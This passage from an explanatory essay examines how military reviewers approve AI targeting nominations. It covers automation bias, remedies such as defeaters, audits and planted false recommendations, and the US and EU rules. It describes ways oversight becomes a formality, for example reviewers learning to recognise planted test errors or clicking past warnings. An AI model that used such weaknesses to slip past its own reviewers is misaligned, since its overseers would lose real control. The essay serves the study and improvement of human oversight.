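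Even a complete count of wrong strikes would not show how well reviewers were doing. The number of wrong strikes is *Npc*, and very different organisations can arrive at the same total. Each row of this invented example starts from 10,000 nominations:

| Nominations that are wrong | Wrong ones that reviewers approve | Errors caught | Wrong strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 450 | 50 |
| 1% | 50% | 50 | 50 |
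| 0.5% | 100% | 0 | 50 |

An outsider who knew only about the 50 wrong strikes could not tell whether the reviewers were an effective safeguard, as in the first row, or did nothing, as in the last. The outsider also could not tell whether to improve the software or the review.

Multiple causes limit what even a well-documented case can establish. The Tornado might have survived if its identification equipment had worked, if the battery had received its communications equipment, or if the software had used narrower criteria. An inquiry can list these causes, but it can't rerun the event without one of them, as an experimenter can in a simulator.

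Testimony is also selective. Officers who felt uneasy about Lavender had more reason to speak to a journalist than colleagues who thought the checks were adequate. Officials who describe the Minab inquiry may want to direct blame towards the software or away from their own command, and Palantir and the IDF have reasons to deny fault. Military secrecy makes these accounts harder to check, because the organisation under suspicion usually holds the logs that could confirm or correct them.

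## Which measures keep a reviewer attentive and responsible?

A military with its own approval logs can measure how well its reviewers catch mistakes and change how they work. Experiments with pilots, students or doctors support some of the possible changes, while others are only proposals. No one has published a test of any of them on people approving real machine nominations.

### Showing the evidence against a recommendation

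One remedy is to display contrary evidence as prominently as the recommendation, for example by putting a recent picture of a building next to the label "military site". Even a reviewer who would never have opened a second system then sees the picture. The best evidence for this remedy comes from Skitka's written scenarios, in which students who saw both sources did not favour the computer. But it won't help people who look at a reading without taking it in, as some of the Berlin students did.

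Someone first has to find the evidence against a recommendation. Veluwenkamp and Buijsman propose building this search into the system through "defeaters", signals that a recommendation may be wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues at Delft describe two kinds. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the data behind a recommendation. A rebutting defeater is evidence for a different conclusion, such as blood results that fit condition B when the system has diagnosed condition A from a scan.

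The Delft researchers think rebutting defeaters are better suited to automation bias. In a case like Minab, an undercutting defeater would have been easier to build, because a program needs only a date to warn that a database entry is years old. To rebut the entry, the program would have had to find a newer picture and recognise a school in it.

No experimental results support either kind of measure yet. Jovchevski and colleagues cite research in which explanations, a related remedy, did not consistently stop people from accepting wrong suggestions and sometimes made the problem worse.

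The main drawback of warnings is that they can overload the reviewer. Suppose 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and a warning appears on 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. The reviewer gets 135 warnings, of which only 40 point to real mistakes, and may learn to click past them. The other ten mistakes carry no warning and may look safer than they would if the system gave no warnings at all.

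Drivers can ignore warnings too. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add more prominent alerts and extra checks through a software update. According to Kahn and colleagues, drivers could easily ignore the instructions and could ignore the new safety features as well. US regulators opened another investigation four months later.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Reviewers who record their own judgment before seeing the machine's can compare the two. People in the datasets that Berger's group analysed usually kept a correct first answer when the AI disagreed, but Holbrook's participants, who could no longer see the evidence, often gave theirs up. Judging first may therefore work only if reviewers can re-examine the evidence.

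A reviewer of nominations knows that the software nominated each building, because that is why the case is on their screen. A unit could avoid this by mixing in ordinary buildings and asking reviewers what each one is used for before revealing which ones the software nominated. This takes time, and it is impractical when the software has drawn on more video than a person could watch. The first judgment also becomes a formality if reviewers type "possible military use" every time and wait to see what the software nominated. A supervisor could detect this by checking how often the first judgments are right.

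### Written reasons and machines that ask questions

Requiring reviewers to write reasons before approving should make them look for evidence, as long as they write before making up their minds. Tetlock's experiment suggests that people who write after deciding mostly defend their decision.

Many organisations demand reasons only from people who disagree with the machine. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that this makes disagreement burdensome and turns the machine's answer into the default. Approving a strike should therefore require at least as much explanation as rejecting one.

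The content of the reasons matters too. "The system is usually right" would fit any target, while "the voice on yesterday's call matches our recordings of this man" is about the case. The Delft researchers argue that a good track record alone cannot justify following a machine against the evidence when lives are at stake. Their argument is moral, but it suggests a practical rule that whoever reads the forms should send back any reason that would fit every target. The rule won't catch a reviewer who pastes in the software's own explanation.

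Haselager and colleagues developed a more demanding version for medicine, the Reflection Machine. It presents the user with questions about why the automated system made a recommendation, what else could explain the evidence and what the system may have overlooked, but doesn't provide answers. The user has to respond before acting. Jovchevski and colleagues want to place such machines where someone has the time and authority to judge, without adding another layer of authorisation.

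The Delft researchers consider the objection that the machine might ask poor questions or have biases of its own, but reply that a question gives the reviewer less to defer to than a factual claim. That is only partly convincing, because questions also direct attention. If the machine always asks about nearby civilians and never about the target's identity, a reviewer may assume that the identity is settled. The researchers accept that the method can't work when people have only seconds to decide, and that answering could become routine. They suggest unpredictable follow-up questions that depend on what the person wrote, but warn that over months a user and a language model could adapt to each other until the exchange becomes superficial.

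In the closest experiment, adding the word "Verify" to the screen did not help Skitka's students. A question about the particular case might work better than a fixed word.

### Preserving moral perception

De Greef and Leveringhaus focus on moral perception, the ability to notice what matters morally in a situation, such as that the figures in a yard are children. Their proposed "partnership architecture" has two main parts. First, the operator and the machine keep concurrent views of the world, so that differences between the views can be noticed. Second, working agreements settle in advance what each will do. For instance, an agreement might bar the software from proposing a strike on a house until the operator has watched recent footage of who goes in and out.

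Unlike most of the other remedies, this could address distance from victims as well as deference to the machine. But it is an untested design proposal, and it depends on operators forming their view independently of the machine. If they rely on the machine's own summary, the two views will agree even when both are wrong.

### One named person and random audits

Naming one person as responsible removes the temptation to rely on someone else, though the evidence for this is indirect. Cymek's pairs became useful when each member expected individual feedback, but Kupfer's participants did not check more when told they were responsible. A name on a form will probably achieve little unless somebody later asks that person about the decision. Naming someone can also make them what Elish calls a moral crumple zone if they lack the time to investigate or the authority to stop a strike. If the named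 person is instead a senior officer, their name could end up on hundreds of approvals they never read.

With random audits, reviewers may later be questioned about any of their decisions. An auditor picks decisions at random, finds out whether they were right and tells the reviewer. Reviewers can't predict which cases the auditor will pick, so they have a reason to take care with all of them. The 2000 accountability experiment supports part of this idea, but it did not test audits.

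Audits could change the behaviour of the imaginary reviewer who wanted only to avoid blame and approved anything with more than about a 9% chance of being right. Suppose auditors examine a fifth of approvals and find every mistake among them. The share of wrong approvals that come to light rises from 5% to 24%. If half of missed threats still come to light, the reviewer's threshold for approval rises to 0.24/(0.24 + 0.50), or about 32%. Auditing a fifth of rejections as well would lower the threshold slightly, to 29%, but would also discourage reviewers from rejecting too much to protect themselves.

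Real auditors would miss some mistakes, because finding out who was in a destroyed building can be dangerous or impossible. The audit becomes a formality if they check only that the paperwork is complete. They would be more useful if they decided the case again from the original evidence before seeing what the reviewer chose.

### Planting false recommendations

An organisation can also insert recommendations it knows are false and count how many its reviewers approve. Airport security uses similar software, which adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

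Planting errors makes mistakes less rare, which gives reviewers more reason to look for them. If one nomination in 100 is wrong and the organisation adds four false ones to every 100, almost one in 20 is wrong. The best evidence for planting errors comes from the Berlin life-support experiments, in which students who saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis were less likely to accept a later wrong one. Experiencing missed alarms did not have this effect, so an organisation that wants to reduce commission errors should plant wrong recommendations rather than missed warnings.

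Planting errors is also the most direct way to estimate *c*, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers accept, but it takes many trials. If a reviewer approves 8 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be from about 19% to 64%. If the reviewer approves 40 of 100, the range narrows to about 30% to 50%.

Approving a fake recommendation could lead to a real strike, so the system would need a reliable block between the approval and the weapon. Reviewers might also dismiss a real threat as a test, or learn to recognise the fakes by their style. An organisation can plant only the kinds of mistakes it has thought of, so if nobody has realised that old database entries are a problem, none of the fakes will contain one.

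### Time, volume and a real chance to refuse

A minimum time per case prevents 20-second approvals, but it doesn't ensure that reviewers spend the time examining the case. A reviewer who has noticed nothing wrong can wait for the timer to run out.

The direct evidence on time pressure is mixed. In the pathology experiment that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, experts in a hurry did not follow wrong AI advice more often, but when they did follow it, their estimates worsened more. It's unclear how this applies to approvals, because a reviewer either accepts a target or doesn't.

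A limit on the number of approvals directly reduces the time pressure on reviewers. The US military reportedly struck about 340 targets a day in the war against Iran. At 20 seconds each, one person could approve them all in under two hours. At 15 minutes each, reviewing every target once would take about 85 hours, or 11 people on eight-hour shifts. A limit would therefore require more staff or fewer strikes. It becomes meaningless if commanders can raise it whenever the queue grows, or if one "case" can contain 50 buildings.

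Whoever sets the pace of review is mostly responsible for it. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that if the officers using the Lavender targeting system did not have enough time to verify its targets, the resulting deaths were due to wrongful use of the system, not automation bias.

Reviewers also need a real alternative to approval, and refusing may not feel like one if it gets them into trouble. The Delft researchers describe a survey in which many Canadian judges and lawyers doubted the reliability of software that predicts reoffending, but preferred to use it because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

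A third option, such as "hold until someone has checked the identity", would let reviewers act on a doubt without proving the machine wrong. Some targets would escape during the delay. The option also needs someone to do the check, or held cases will return to reviewers with no new information and pressure to decide quickly.

### What happened when overseers got a better interface

In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they oversaw an AI assistant that helped 159 students with statistics. Each week the tutors read at least five anonymised conversations and wrote down how the assistant should have behaved. They found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything.

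In the ninth week, the researchers made six changes. Tutors could now filter conversations, save them for later, share them with one another and message students. They also received comments on their feedback, and the researchers revised the assistant's instructions once to reflect what the tutors had written.

After about three weeks, the tutors valued the filter and the sharing most. Seven of the eight gave higher ratings for mastery, their sense of being able to do the task well. But they still doubted that their interventions mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that an interface can't resolve this doubt if overseers never see what their interventions lead to. This is a reason to share audit results with reviewers.

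The study had no comparison group and did not count how many errors the tutors caught, so it is evidence about the experience of oversight rather than its accuracy. Tutors also gave contradictory feedback on similar conversations and asked for a common standard, without which accuracy is hard to measure. Similarly, a military has to settle who counts as a lawful target before it can count how many wrong nominations its reviewers miss.

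### Where the remedies conflict

Some measures on this list can undermine others, so an organisation can't simply adopt them all. A daily target for cleared cases can undo the benefit of holding reviewers accountable for accuracy, and adding reviewers to meet the target spreads responsibility across more people.

Sharing cases with colleagues made the tutors' work more rewarding, but a reviewer who has heard a colleague's opinion can no longer judge independently. Some tutors also enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers. Faas and colleagues warn that overseers who learn the task from the system may come to depend on it for the judgment they need to assess its output.

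Narrowing a reviewer's options creates the hardest conflict to resolve, because the drone overseers with only one available action made the best decisions but felt the least responsible. In that experiment, the AI always left the correct action available when there was one, which no targeting system can guarantee. If careful testing showed that narrower options prevented wrong strikes, it would be hard to justify accepting more deaths so that reviewers feel more responsible. The people who chose the options should then be held responsible for them.

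### What the rules require

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" and requires realistic testing and training. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that neither this version nor the previous one makes clear what level is appropriate or who decides. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapon systems, which adds to the doubt about whether it covers nomination software.

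Similar phrases are common elsewhere. British policy refers to "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles refer to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

The US rules may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon by memorandum to rewrite the directive. Five days later, a Senate committee finished a draft defence bill that would put the phrase about human judgment into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would require covered systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, and the Pentagon to track failures and near misses. The office responsible for testing faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

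NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. That wording seems to cover nomination software more clearly than the directive does, but the bill does not specify what the judgment would involve. The bill had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it.

Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security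 purposes.

Neither the directive nor Article 14 explicitly requires anyone to measure how often reviewers reject wrong recommendations, and both can be satisfied without it. The directive's realistic testing could include this measurement, and a developer could use it to show that oversight works. The Senate's proposed record of near misses would help investigators learn from the mistakes that reviewers caught. They would also need to know how many wrong nominations reviewers missed to calculate a rate, since 50 recorded catches could accompany five misses or 500.
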